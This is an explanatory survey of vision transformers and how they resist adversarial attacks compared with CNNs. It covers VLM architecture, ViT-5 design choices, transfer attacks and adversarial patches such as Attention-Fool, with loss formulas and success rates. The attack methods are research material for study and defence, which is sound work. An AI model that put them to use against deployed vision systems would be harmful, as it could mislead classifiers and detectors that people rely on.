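A vision-language model (VLM) usually has an image encoder, a language model and a small network between them called the projector. The encoder produces a vector for each image patch, and the projector converts it to the length of the language model's word embeddings. The converted vectors enter the language model's sequence along with the words of the user's question, and attention treats both alike. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) gives the layout of InternVL, a well-known family of VLMs, as "ViT-MLP-LLM".

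Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built 210 VLMs by pairing 70 encoder configurations, most of them ViTs, with three small language models. They first trained only the projector on about 558,000 examples, then trained the projector and the language model together on about 665,000 more. They kept the image encoder frozen throughout, so a VLM built this way contains an exact copy of the public encoder.

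When Yang and colleagues ranked the VLMs by average score on 11 benchmarks, the top eleven all used SigLIP 2 encoders. Encoders trained with captions generally did better than those trained on images alone, although the best choice depended on the language model. The popularity of a few encoders gives attackers a reason to study them closely. Connecting an image encoder to a language model also removes one difference between text and images, because the language model now receives vectors that match no word in its vocabulary and change smoothly with the pixels.

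### Generating images

Transformers have also become common in diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The diffusion transformer, which Peebles and Xie published in 2023, cuts the noisy image into patches and passes them through ViT-style layers. Unlike a classifier, it needs an output for every patch, because it has to estimate the noise in each one.

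In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) replaced the standard ViT layers in SiT, a later diffusion transformer, with modernised ones to test whether the improvements also helped with image generation. SiT's FID score, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, fell from 2.06 to 1.84 (lower is better).

### Which language-model parts suit images

*ViT-5* mainly examines the changes that language models had accumulated since 2017. The ViT had changed much less, and SigLIP 2 still uses essentially the 2020 design. Wang and colleagues kept the alternating attention and MLP layers and varied seven smaller parts. They trained on ImageNet alone, so differences in data can't explain the results. The table shows how undoing each choice in the finished model affects accuracy, averaged over three model sizes.

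| Change to ViT-5 | Accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Replace the plain MLP with SwiGLU | −0.42 |
| Remove LayerScale | −0.29 |
| Remove rotary positions | −0.24 |
| Remove register tokens | −0.17 |
| Replace RMSNorm with layer normalisation | −0.15 |
| Remove query-key normalisation | −0.12 |
| Restore the constants added to queries, keys and values | −0.06 |

These effects are small. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so 0.06 points is a difference of 30 images, which another training run might reverse.

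RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Unlike layer normalisation, it doesn't subtract the mean first, so it needs slightly less computation. In the Base model it added about 0.2 points. Query-key normalisation applies RMSNorm to each query and key before their dot product. It improved accuracy little but prevented sudden jumps in the loss during training. It also limits how large attention scores can get, which matters for some attacks. Register tokens are a few extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any patch.

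SwiGLU, the gated MLP found in most recent language models, computes two expanded versions of each vector and multiplies one by a smooth function of the other. The second acts as a gate that can shut off individual entries. LayerScale, which came from image models, multiplies each entry of a layer's output by a learned number before adding it to the residual stream. In the Base model the combinations scored as follows:

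| | Plain MLP | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| Without LayerScale | 83.86% | 83.94% |
| With LayerScale | 84.16% | 83.70% |

Wang and colleagues call the problem "over-gating" because SwiGLU and LayerScale each suppress some entries, and together they leave too few active. They tested models only up to 449 million parameters and warn that larger ones may behave differently. DINOv3, with 6.7 billion parameters, uses SwiGLU and, by their account, LayerScale. In the much smaller NEPA, adding SwiGLU to a model with LayerScale raised accuracy from 81.1% to 81.3% when query-key normalisation was present, but made training fail when it was absent. The two parts therefore don't always clash in image models. Xu and colleagues found no gain from adding LayerScale, rotary positions or query-key normalisation to MAE, so the value of a part also depends on the training objective.

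Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on the offset between the two tokens. The image version uses both the row and the column. It made ViT-5 much less sensitive to changes in image size. After training at 224 × 224 pixels, ViT-5 lost no noticeable accuracy at sizes up to 512 × 512, while the accuracy of DeiT-III, an improved DeiT with only learned positions, fell quickly as images grew.

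ViT-5 also keeps the learned position embeddings, which supply a patch's absolute place in the frame. RoPE leaves this out. Wang and colleagues argue that with RoPE alone, a picture and a copy with its patches in mirrored order would be equivalent to the model, which seems too strong. If the query is (1, 0), the key is (0, 1) and a step of one patch to the right rotates the key by 30°, the score is −0.5 when the key's patch is on the right and 0.5 when it is on the left, so mirroring changes the score. The group expected the issue to matter little for classification.

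ViT-5-Base reached 84.2% on ImageNet, compared with 83.8% for DeiT-III-Base, and ConvNeXt-B, a CNN of about the same size, also scored 83.8%. Wang and colleagues then copied whole configurations from language models into a Large ViT, using 384 × 384 images:

| Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ViT | 84.85% |
| DeiT-III | 85.39% |
| GPT-oss | 85.64% |
| Qwen | 85.66% |
| LLaMA | 85.73% |
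| Gemma 3 | 85.75% |
| ViT-5 | 86.00% |

They take this as evidence that language-model designs don't transfer directly. But Gemma 3's configuration alone gave 0.90 of the 1.15 points that ViT-5 gained over the original, and all four language configurations beat DeiT-III's. The results fit at least as well with the view that most of what helps a text transformer also helps an image transformer, with some final adjustment.

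### A language model's weights applied to images

In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) asked whether learned weights, as well as the architecture, could transfer from language to vision. They froze the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2, which had learned only from text, and trained a new input layer, a new output layer, the position embeddings and the scale and shift parameters in layer normalisation. The trained parts made up about 0.086% of the base model's 124 million parameters. Information could pass between image patches only through attention weights learned from text.

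For CIFAR-10, they cut each 32 × 32 picture into 64 patches. They ran the same test on frozen transformers with other starting weights:

| Source of the frozen weights | CIFAR-10 | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Text (GPT-2) | 68.2% | 98.0% |
| Random numbers | 61.7% | 91.7% |
| A task of memorising strings of bits | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Labelled images (ViT) | 72.5% | 97.8% |

Pre-training on text raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 6.5 points over random weights, so something learned from language did help with pictures, but the transformer reached most of that accuracy without it. A frozen random LSTM, an older type of sequence model, reached only 34.4%, or 43.5% with parts added to match the transformer, which suggests that much of the transformer's accuracy came from its architecture. On the digits, pre-training on memorising bits worked nearly as well as pre-training on text.

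Lu and colleagues also reported that the frozen model performed about as well as a transformer trained fully on the task. A larger frozen GPT-2 scored 72.1%, and the fully trained transformer scored 70.3%. The comparison is weak because the larger GPT-2 had 36 layers and the fully trained model had only 3, since deeper ones were hard to train on so little data. Both scores are also far below the 93.8% of Cordonnier and colleagues' small attention model. Later in 2021, Rothermel and colleagues attributed the advantage of freezing to poorly tuned learning rates. They found that text pre-training still helped with proper tuning, but only when they fine-tuned the whole model.

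### Shared and unshared parts

The table below compares a typical current language model with a typical image encoder. Both sides have exceptions. BERT has no causal mask, NEPA trains with one, and the language model inside a VLM takes continuous image vectors as well as words.

| Part | Language model | Image encoder | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Queries, keys and values with a softmax | The same formula | Yes |
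| Residual stream | Each layer adds to a running vector | The same | Yes |
| Normalisation | Usually RMSNorm | Layer normalisation or RMSNorm | Yes, with variants |
| MLP | Usually SwiGLU | Plain or SwiGLU | Yes, with variants |
| Input | Discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary | Patches with continuous pixel values | No |
| Attention mask | Each token draws on itself and earlier ones | Each patch draws on all patches | No |
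| Training objective | Predict the next token | Match captions, match a teacher, restore hidden patches or predict labels | Partly, through masked prediction |
| Output | A probability for every vocabulary entry | A vector for the image and one for each patch | No |

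## Whether replacing convolution with attention made image models safer

ViTs and CNNs can learn from the same labelled photographs, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture than comparing a text transformer with a ViT, where data and training also differ. Several groups compared ViTs with CNNs in 2021 and reached conflicting conclusions.

### Very small changes

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) made an early case that ViTs resist attacks better than convolutional models. They downloaded trained models and ran AutoAttack on them, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. ViT-S/16 and a ResNet-50 variant were equally accurate on ordinary images (77.6%). When the attack could change each colour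 value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, robust accuracy was 48.1% for the ViT and 13.2% for the ResNet.

Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level, so saving the picture would round it away. At a limit of 0.01, or about two and a half levels, no model in the main comparison kept more than 0.1% accuracy.

Shao and colleagues attributed the ViTs' lead to the patterns each kind of model relies on. They split each PGD perturbation into a coarse part, which varies slowly across the picture, and a fine-grained part, and added only one of them to the image. As the perturbation limit rose from 0.001 to 0.01, the coarse part lowered each model's accuracy by about 16 points. The fine-grained part cut the ResNet's accuracy from 47.7% to 3.3%, but ViT-B/16's only from 66.3% to 33.4%. CNNs seem to depend more on fine edges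 and textures, which a small perturbation can easily disturb. Putting a ResNet in front of ViT-B/16 made it more accurate on ordinary images but cut its accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.8% to 27.7%.

This may well be right about fine detail, but the same results make it hard to credit attention. MLP-Mixer, which cuts images into patches like a ViT but has no attention, kept 34.5%. Swin, which uses attention only within windows, kept 7.9%, less than the 16.7% of VGG-16, a plain CNN from 2014. The models also differed in training data and recipe. Shao and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that any single recipe would favour some architectures over others. That is a fair point, but it leaves open how much of the gap the recipes caused.

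*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) allowed much larger changes, up to 0.062 per colour value on ImageNet. The researchers attacked three ViTs, two ordinary ResNets and two of Google's heavily pre-trained BiT ResNets. All seven fell to 0% accuracy under PGD and three other strong attacks. Under the single-step attack of 2014, ViT-L/16 kept 27.9% accuracy, ResNet-50 kept 11.8% and the larger BiT kept 60.9%, so testing with that weaker attack alone would have made a CNN look safest.

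### Matching size and training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters with a ViT-B of 86 million that was trained differently. They instead trained DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs each. On ordinary images, DeiT-S reached 76.8% accuracy and the ResNet 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with perturbations limited to 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% and the ResNet 17.8%, a far smaller lead than Shao and colleagues had found. At a limit of 4/255, or about 0.016, both scored 0%.

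Bai and colleagues compared the models at that larger limit after adversarial training, which feeds a model adversarial examples as it learns. DeiT-S scored 35.50% and the ResNet 26.41%. They then replaced the ResNet's activation function, max(0, x), with GELU, the smooth curve that ViTs use. The slope of max(0, x) jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and earlier work had found that such jumps weaken adversarial training. With GELU, the ResNet scored 35.51%, which differs from DeiT-S's score by about five of the 50,000 test images.

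Bai and colleagues describe this as giving the CNN part of the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the network. The experiment therefore shows that attention wasn't needed to close the gap, but not that architecture is irrelevant, because a small component of the network, which any CNN can adopt, accounted for the gap. The models' training also still differed in optimiser and augmentation, because the ResNet's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser, AdamW, and became unstable with the transformer's heavy augmentation.

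Attacks with visible patches gave similar results. Under an attack that pastes up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the picture, DeiT-S was 47.7% accurate and the ResNet 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and so gives a model practice with foreign patches. Adding only CutMix to the ResNet's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%.

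Bai and colleagues did find a difference on unusual images not designed to fool a particular model. They tested on ImageNet-A, which contains difficult natural photographs; ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur and noise; and Stylized-ImageNet, which removes an object's usual texture but keeps its shape. The difference remained after they tuned the ResNet's optimiser, learning-rate schedule and augmentation for these tests.

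| Model | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

Training the ResNet to imitate DeiT-S didn't help much either. It reached only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet still reached 10.9%. After 300 epochs of training, DeiT-S also beat ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A, but by only 1.6 points. ResNet-101 has twice as many parameters as DeiT-S and similar accuracy on ordinary images. These results are decent evidence that something in the transformer's design helps with unusual images. They are weaker evidence that attention is responsible, because Bai and colleagues didn't try GELU in the ResNet here, and switching to GELU had closed the adversarial gap.

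### Why another matched comparison disagreed

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) also matched the training but came to nearly the opposite conclusions. They compared 49 architectures and found transformers more robust than CNNs to adversarial changes but less robust to natural ones such as blur. Differences between the two studies' set-ups explain most of the conflict.

Tang and colleagues trained every model with the light augmentation usual for CNNs: random crops, flips and colour changes. ViTs do badly with so little augmentation, and Tang's ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues had let DeiT-S keep the heavy augmentation it needs and then searched for the best recipe for the ResNet. Both approaches are reasonable, but Tang's compares the architectures under a common training recipe and Bai's under recipes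 that suit them.

Tang and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 with DeiT's recipe. Its score on corrupted images rose from 30.0 to 41.5, about level with the 41.4 of a ResNet-50 trained with light augmentation. (Higher is better here, unlike the error in the table above.) Its resistance to the smallest adversarial changes fell from 22.3% to 18.7%. The heavy augmentation that ViTs usually get therefore improves their results on natural corruptions and slightly worsens them on adversarial ones. Tang and colleagues explain much of the conflict in the literature this way.

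The adversarial results conflict even less. Tang and colleagues ranked undefended models by their resistance to changes of up to 0.5/255. Bai and colleagues had also found a small lead for the transformer for changes of that size. Bai and colleagues' main finding, a tie, came from defended models at a limit eight times as large.

| Study | Models | Largest change per colour value | ViT or DeiT | CNN |
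|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Undefended, separate recipes | 0.001 | 48.1% | 13.2% |
| Bai and colleagues | Undefended, similar size | 0.001 | 22.1% | 17.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Undefended, light augmentation | 0.002 | 22.3% | 9.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | Undefended, similar size | 0.016 | 0% | 0% |
| Mahmood and colleagues | Undefended, separate recipes | 0.062 | 0% | 0% |
| Bai and colleagues | Adversarially trained, GELU in both | 0.016 | 35.50% | 35.51% |

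The rows are only roughly comparable. Tang and colleagues required an image to survive several attacks. Like Mahmood and colleagues, they counted only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack. The CNN in the third row is a wide ResNet with 101 layers. Still, it is fairly clear that an undefended ViT has an advantage against changes too small to matter much in practice, and that it loses this advantage well before the changes become visible. Tang and colleagues' ViT-B/16 had already fallen to 0.06% at 2/255.

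### Defended models in 2026

Undefended CNNs and vision transformers offer almost no protection against a white-box attacker, so the useful comparison now is between defended models. As of April 2026, the top two entries for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, were WideResNets, a type of CNN. The leader kept 73.71% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. WideResNets also held the top two places for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, where the leader kept 42.66%.

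This doesn't show that convolution is safer. CIFAR's small pictures and training sets suit convolutional networks, which have built-in assumptions about images. The CIFAR-10 leader also trained on 300 million synthetic images, so data and computing power may explain its position better than its architecture does.

On ImageNet, both transformers and CNNs do well with adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) cites Swin-L, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-L, a CNN, as examples of large models with impressive results. Singh, Croce and Hein developed a training scheme that worked for both ConvNeXts and ViTs. They also found that replacing the ViT's plain patch-cutting step with a few convolutional layers made it more resistant to kinds of perturbation absent from training. Shao and colleagues had found that convolution in front of a ViT made it easier to attack,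 but their models had no adversarial training, which can apparently reverse a component's effect.

Adversarial training has improved robustness more than the choice between convolution and attention. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench average 46.7% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255, where undefended models of both kinds score zero.

### Attacks that cross from one family to the other

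Early evidence suggested that architecture mattered a great deal for black-box attackers who rely on transfer. Mahmood and colleagues made adversarial examples on one model and tested them on another, keeping the best result from three attacks. On ImageNet, examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled ViT-L/16 89.1% of the time, and those made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 86.7% of the time. Transfer between the two families was much weaker, especially from ResNet to ViT. Examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-L/16 18.8% of the time, while those made on ViT-L/16 fooled ResNet-50 43.7% of the time.

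Differences other than attention could also affect how well adversarial examples transfer between these models. Examples made on the smaller BiT, which is also a ResNet, fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time, less often than those made on the ViT. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer less well between two CNNs with different training than from a transformer to a CNN.

Mahmood and colleagues tried to turn weak transfer into a defence. Their system contained a ViT and a BiT and picked one at random for each image, so that an example made for one would often meet the other. A white-box attacker defeated it on ImageNet 91.8% of the time by following both gradients at once. For one CNN and one ViT, the direction of each step is the sign of

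G = α_C ∇L_C + α_V (φ ⊙ ∇L_V)

where L_C and L_V are the two models' losses, α_C and α_V balance them, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The map φ gives more weight to pixels that the ViT attends to. It only guides the attack, which doesn't try to change the attention weights themselves. Against attackers without access to the gradients, the pair did better. One attack, which only queries the system and adjusts the image, left it with 32.1 points more robust accuracy on ImageNet than a single model.

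Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, asked whether transfer from ViTs was weak because of the models or because of the attacks. A standard attack uses only the class token that leaves the last layer. But a ViT has a class token after every layer, and the final classifier can read each of them. If f₁ to f_n are the layers and g is the classifier, a single ViT contains n classifiers:

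F_k(x) = g(f_k(…f₁(x)…)), for k = 1, …, n

An attack on all the classifiers together has to find changes that mislead the model at many depths, which makes those changes less likely to depend on quirks of the last layer. The early classifiers were nearly useless at first because training had not fitted their tokens to g. Naseer and colleagues therefore added a small module after each layer and trained only those modules, for one pass through ImageNet.

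Examples made on DeiT-B with a common momentum-based attack fooled ResNet-152 44.7% of the time. Attacking all the layers raised this to 54.3%, and the added modules raised it to 70.2%. Examples made on larger DeiTs had transferred no better than those made on small ones, but with the new method they transferred clearly better. Naseer and colleagues concluded that the earlier attacks had caused the poor transfer, and later results support this.

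Wang, Ge and colleagues reran more than a hundred transfer attacks under common conditions in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (February 2026). They made most of the adversarial examples on ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and tested them on other models.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | VGG-16 (CNN) | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic momentum attack | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
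| MEF, the best method that only refines the gradient steps | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS, the best attack that transforms the input | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

OPS combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image, so features peculiar to the source model tend to average out. It reduces the gap between VGG-16 and ViT from 43 points to 8. There is almost no gap in the other direction, where the best attack made on a ViT fooled four CNNs 84% of the time on average and three other transformers 86% of the time. Low transfer between the families was mostly a limitation of the attacks of 2021, and a defence that relies on it, such as the random pair of models, now looks much less secure against this kind of attacker.

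Attacks that aim for a specific wrong label still transfer less well from convolutional networks to transformers than between convolutional networks. The best such attack built on ResNet-50 succeeded 80.5% of the time against VGG-16 and 41.5% against ViT. Adversarial training still helps more than switching architectures. Even OPS fooled an adversarially trained model only 60.9% of the time, and many of those errors would probably have occurred without an attack, since the basic attack already "succeeded" 40.6% of the time.

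### Whether the weakness comes from the data

If changing the architecture makes so little difference, the vulnerability may come from the training data. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain many patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy rewards using them. On this account, an adversarial example works by replacing the fragile patterns of one class with those of another.

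Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. They took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and stored it with the label "cat". They did this for the whole training set, choosing the new labels at random, and then trained a new network on only these pictures. To a person, almost every label was wrong. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, each class always received the label of the next class in the list, so any visible content the network learned would point to the wrong answer. The network still classified 43.7% correctly. The changes, though invisible to people, must have contained information that also helps classify unaltered pictures.

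The theory predicts that any network that learns to classify the same photographs accurately should pick up many of the same fragile patterns, and that adversarial examples should transfer between networks to the extent that they share those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found some support for this among CNNs, where the designs that learned best from the altered pictures were also the ones that attacks from the same source fooled most often. The 2026 results extend the pattern to ViTs, since examples built to avoid the quirks of one model fool both families. A text transformer and a ViT would share only the tendency to use whatever predicts the answer, and would not have fragile patterns in common just because both use attention.

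Shao and colleagues connect their findings to this theory by likening the fine-grained detail that CNNs rely on to the fragile patterns. But they assume that such patterns are specific to each model and therefore transfer badly. That is hard to reconcile with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, who used the same patterns to explain why adversarial examples transfer at all.

*Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, published by Preetum Nakkiran later in 2019, was the main reply. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained on the same data, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal pictures. Nakkiran also built an artificial dataset with no fragile predictive patterns and showed that a network trained on a small, partly mislabelled sample of it could still be vulnerable. Some adversarial examples are therefore faults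 of a particular model. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, as they had claimed only that fragile patterns explain many of the others. A single perturbation may well exploit both fragile patterns and the faults of one model, which would explain why a basic attack on a ResNet rarely fools a ViT while a better one on the same ResNet usually does.

A later objection applies more directly to current image encoders, many of which learn without class labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues tested whether the fragile patterns remain useful under other training objectives, including contrastive learning and masked-image prediction. The patterns were much less useful there than in training with labels. This suggests that their usefulness depends on the training task as well as the photographs, so two models with the same architecture and training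 images could still have different weaknesses if one learned from labels and the other learned by predicting hidden patches.

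## Adversarial patches and attention sinks

A ViT turns a 224 × 224 image into 196 patch tokens, and an adversarial patch can fill exactly one of them. Every other token can attend to that token directly, and an attacker wants them all to do so. Even without an attack, a token with little content, such as the first word of a text or a piece of plain background, often receives most of the attention in a trained transformer. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

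### Drawing every query to one patch

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, argued that ordinary attacks on ViTs mostly overlook the attention weights. PGD follows the gradient, and a gradient can pass through an attention head in two ways. If A is the matrix of attention weights, X the tokens and W_V the value matrix, the head's output is AXW_V, and the product rule gives

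∇(AXW_V) = [(∇A)X + A·1]W_V

where 1 stands for a matrix of ones. The first term covers changes in how much attention each token gets. The second covers changes in what the tokens pass on, with the attention weights held fixed. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two on a natural image and found that in ViTs and DeiTs the first was typically smaller by a factor of about 20. PGD therefore mostly alters the patch's value and treats the attention weights as constants.

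The softmax causes this. A key's attention weight a changes with the key's own score at the rate a(1 − a). This rate is 0.25 when a is 0.5, but only about 0.005 when 197 tokens share the attention equally, and about 0.01 when one key already has 99% of it. A patch that gets little attention therefore gives the attacker almost no gradient to follow, even if a large change in its score would give it nearly all the attention.

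Lovisotto and colleagues ran a simulation with random vectors to find out when such a change is feasible. The attacker could alter one vector and had to make at least 95% of the queries give its key an attention weight of 0.99 or more. Smaller alterations were enough when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors had more entries, and when the average input was further from zero. In the last case, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, so moving one key towards the queries brings it closer to all of them.

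Trained ViTs seem to meet these conditions. The largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices is one measure of how much they can magnify a small change. In the first layer of a Base-sized model, this value was 0.80 before training, 61 in a trained ViT and 175 in a trained DeiT.

The group's attack, Attention-Fool, adds a loss computed on the scores before the softmax. If B_ji is the score that query j gives to the patch's key i, the loss for one head is

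L = (1/n) Σ_j B_ji

where n is the number of queries. The attacker maximises it together with the usual classification loss. To combine heads, and then layers, the method takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of their losses, which favours fooling a few heads thoroughly over nudging all of them slightly. It also rescales queries and keys to an average length of 1, so that heads with naturally large scores don't dominate. A variant uses only the class token's query, since the model reads its answer from that token.

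Lovisotto and colleagues tested downloaded models on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a 16 × 16 pixel patch in the top left corner of each. The patch covered 0.5% of the standard images and 0.17% of the 384 × 384 ones. The last column below shows results for the class-token variant, also with momentum, which averages the gradient over several steps.

| Model | No attack | PGD | PGD with momentum | Attention-Fool |
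|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 69.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-Base | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-Base, 384 × 384 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-Base | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-Base, 384 × 384 | 82.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | not applicable |

The most striking result, 0% accuracy with 0.5% of the image changed, owes little to the new loss, because PGD with momentum had already reduced ViT-Tiny's accuracy to 0%. The loss made a clearer difference on the ViT-Base models, especially the one with larger images. It did better than the similar attack in *Patch-Fool* (2022), which tries to raise the attention weights after the softmax and so runs into the small gradients again. Patch-Fool's loss, used without its method of choosing a location, left ViT-Base with 17.5% accuracy.

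The results for DETR, the object detector that combines a CNN with a transformer, are better evidence that misdirected attention causes the damage. The group tried to make DETR miss objects by drawing attention to one token out of at least 625. They measured its performance by mean average precision (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 100, and ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch so that the score would reflect the rest of the picture.

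| DETR version | No attack | Ordinary attack | With the attention loss | Attention loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 29.5 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 10.2 |

Only one of the four versions fell below 3 mAP on 100 test images with a patch covering up to 0.64% of the picture. In that version, however, the attack worked just as well when it was designed only to redirect attention in the transformer's first layer, without using the detector's output.

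### Matched tests of transformers and CNNs

The ResNet-50 in the first table survived the patch much better than the ViTs, but the comparison is unfair in two ways. The models were trained differently, and Lovisotto and colleagues noted that a patch in the centre might hurt a CNN more than one in the corner. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, addressed both problems by training a ResNet-50 with the same settings as DeiT-small and a ResNet-18 with those of DeiT-tiny, and by averaging over patch positions. Their attack optimised every pixel of one or more patches aligned with the DeiT's tokens. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that the attack made the models misclassify.

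| Patches attacked | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 77.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.2% |

Natural corruptions, unlike adversarial patches, did less harm to DeiT-small than to ResNet-50. When Gu and colleagues applied blur, noise and similar corruptions to 96 of the 196 patches, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet-50 18.2%. Their attention maps suggest that the DeiT's flexible attention explains both results, since the model gave less attention to corrupted patches and more to an adversarial patch.

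Bai and colleagues found that a ResNet trained with CutMix was about as resistant to patches as DeiT-S. CutMix can't explain the difference here, because Gu's ResNets used DeiT's training recipe, which includes it. The attacks are a more likely reason. Bai's attack used textured patches covering up to a tenth of the picture, whereas Gu's optimised the pixels of a patch aligned with a single token. When Gu and colleagues placed the patch at random, so that it could straddle several tokens, its success rate against DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%.

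The success of a finished patch also depended on its alignment with the token grid. A patch made for DeiT-tiny worked only 2.5% of the time after a one-pixel shift, but 29% of the time after a 16-pixel shift, which made it fill the neighbouring token exactly. On ResNet-18, a patch shifted by 16 pixels worked 0.5% of the time.

Gu and colleagues then tried the same attack on other designs. MLP-Mixer, which has patches but no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to ResNet-50's. Swin, which limits attention to windows, was about as robust as the CNNs, and a hybrid of convolution and attention came in between. This is fairly strong evidence that attention across the whole image makes a small, well-fitted patch more dangerous. These tests come closer to isolating the effect of one part of the transformer than the comparisons of faint, image-wide perturbations did.

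Attention isn't the only influence, though. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had a fooling rate of 51.3% with one extra normalisation technique and 71.1% with two. This difference of about 20 points is roughly two thirds of the gap between DeiT-small and ResNet-50 for a single patch. A simple account based on large query-key weights also fits the results for DeiT-Base and ViT-Base poorly. The two models have the same architecture, and DeiT-Base has the larger weights in all six layers that Lovisotto and colleagues list, yet it kept 13.1% accuracy while ViT-Base kept 0.1%. The training recipe must therefore matter in some other way.

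Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, found a similarly wide spread in attack success rates among four ViTs of the same size with different pre-training. They adapted a method for making wearable patches, originally designed for CNN detectors, to hide people from a ViT that sorts pictures into "person" and "non-person". The method adds simulated creases, which were meant to keep the pattern working on clothing. The attack succeeded 40% of the time against one of Google's ViTs, 65% against DINOv3 and 99.97% against Meta's first DINO model.

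Cools and colleagues describe this as transfer, but they seem to have optimised a patch on each ViT, which is porting the method. The patches covered 30 to 60% of the picture, so some may have worked partly by hiding the person. The results show that the CNN method can be adapted to ViTs, but provide little evidence about attention.

### Whether a limit on the scores would help

If the danger is that one key can take nearly all the attention, a limit on attention scores might reduce it. A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a query gives 196 keys a score of 0 and the attacker's key a score of s. The attacker's share of the attention is then

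e^s / (e^s + 196)

To reach 99%, e^s must be 99 × 196 = 19,404, so s must be about 9.9. Ordinary attention allows a score that high.

Query-key normalisation limits the scores by applying RMSNorm to every query and key. A learned gain then rescales each entry. If all gains are 1 and a head uses vectors of 64 numbers, every query and key has length √64 = 8. The dot product of a query and a key then can't exceed 64, and dividing by √64 caps the score at 8. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the attacker's share is at most 2,981/3,177, or about 94%.

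| Score of the attacker's key | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 5.3 | 50% |
| 8 (the cap) | 94% |
| 9.9 | 99% |

A score of 8 also requires the key to point in exactly the same direction as the query. One key can't do that for many different queries, so the attacker's key would score lower with most of them. The cap matters more in longer sequences. With 2,499 other keys scoring 0, a key that scores 8 gets only 54% of the attention.

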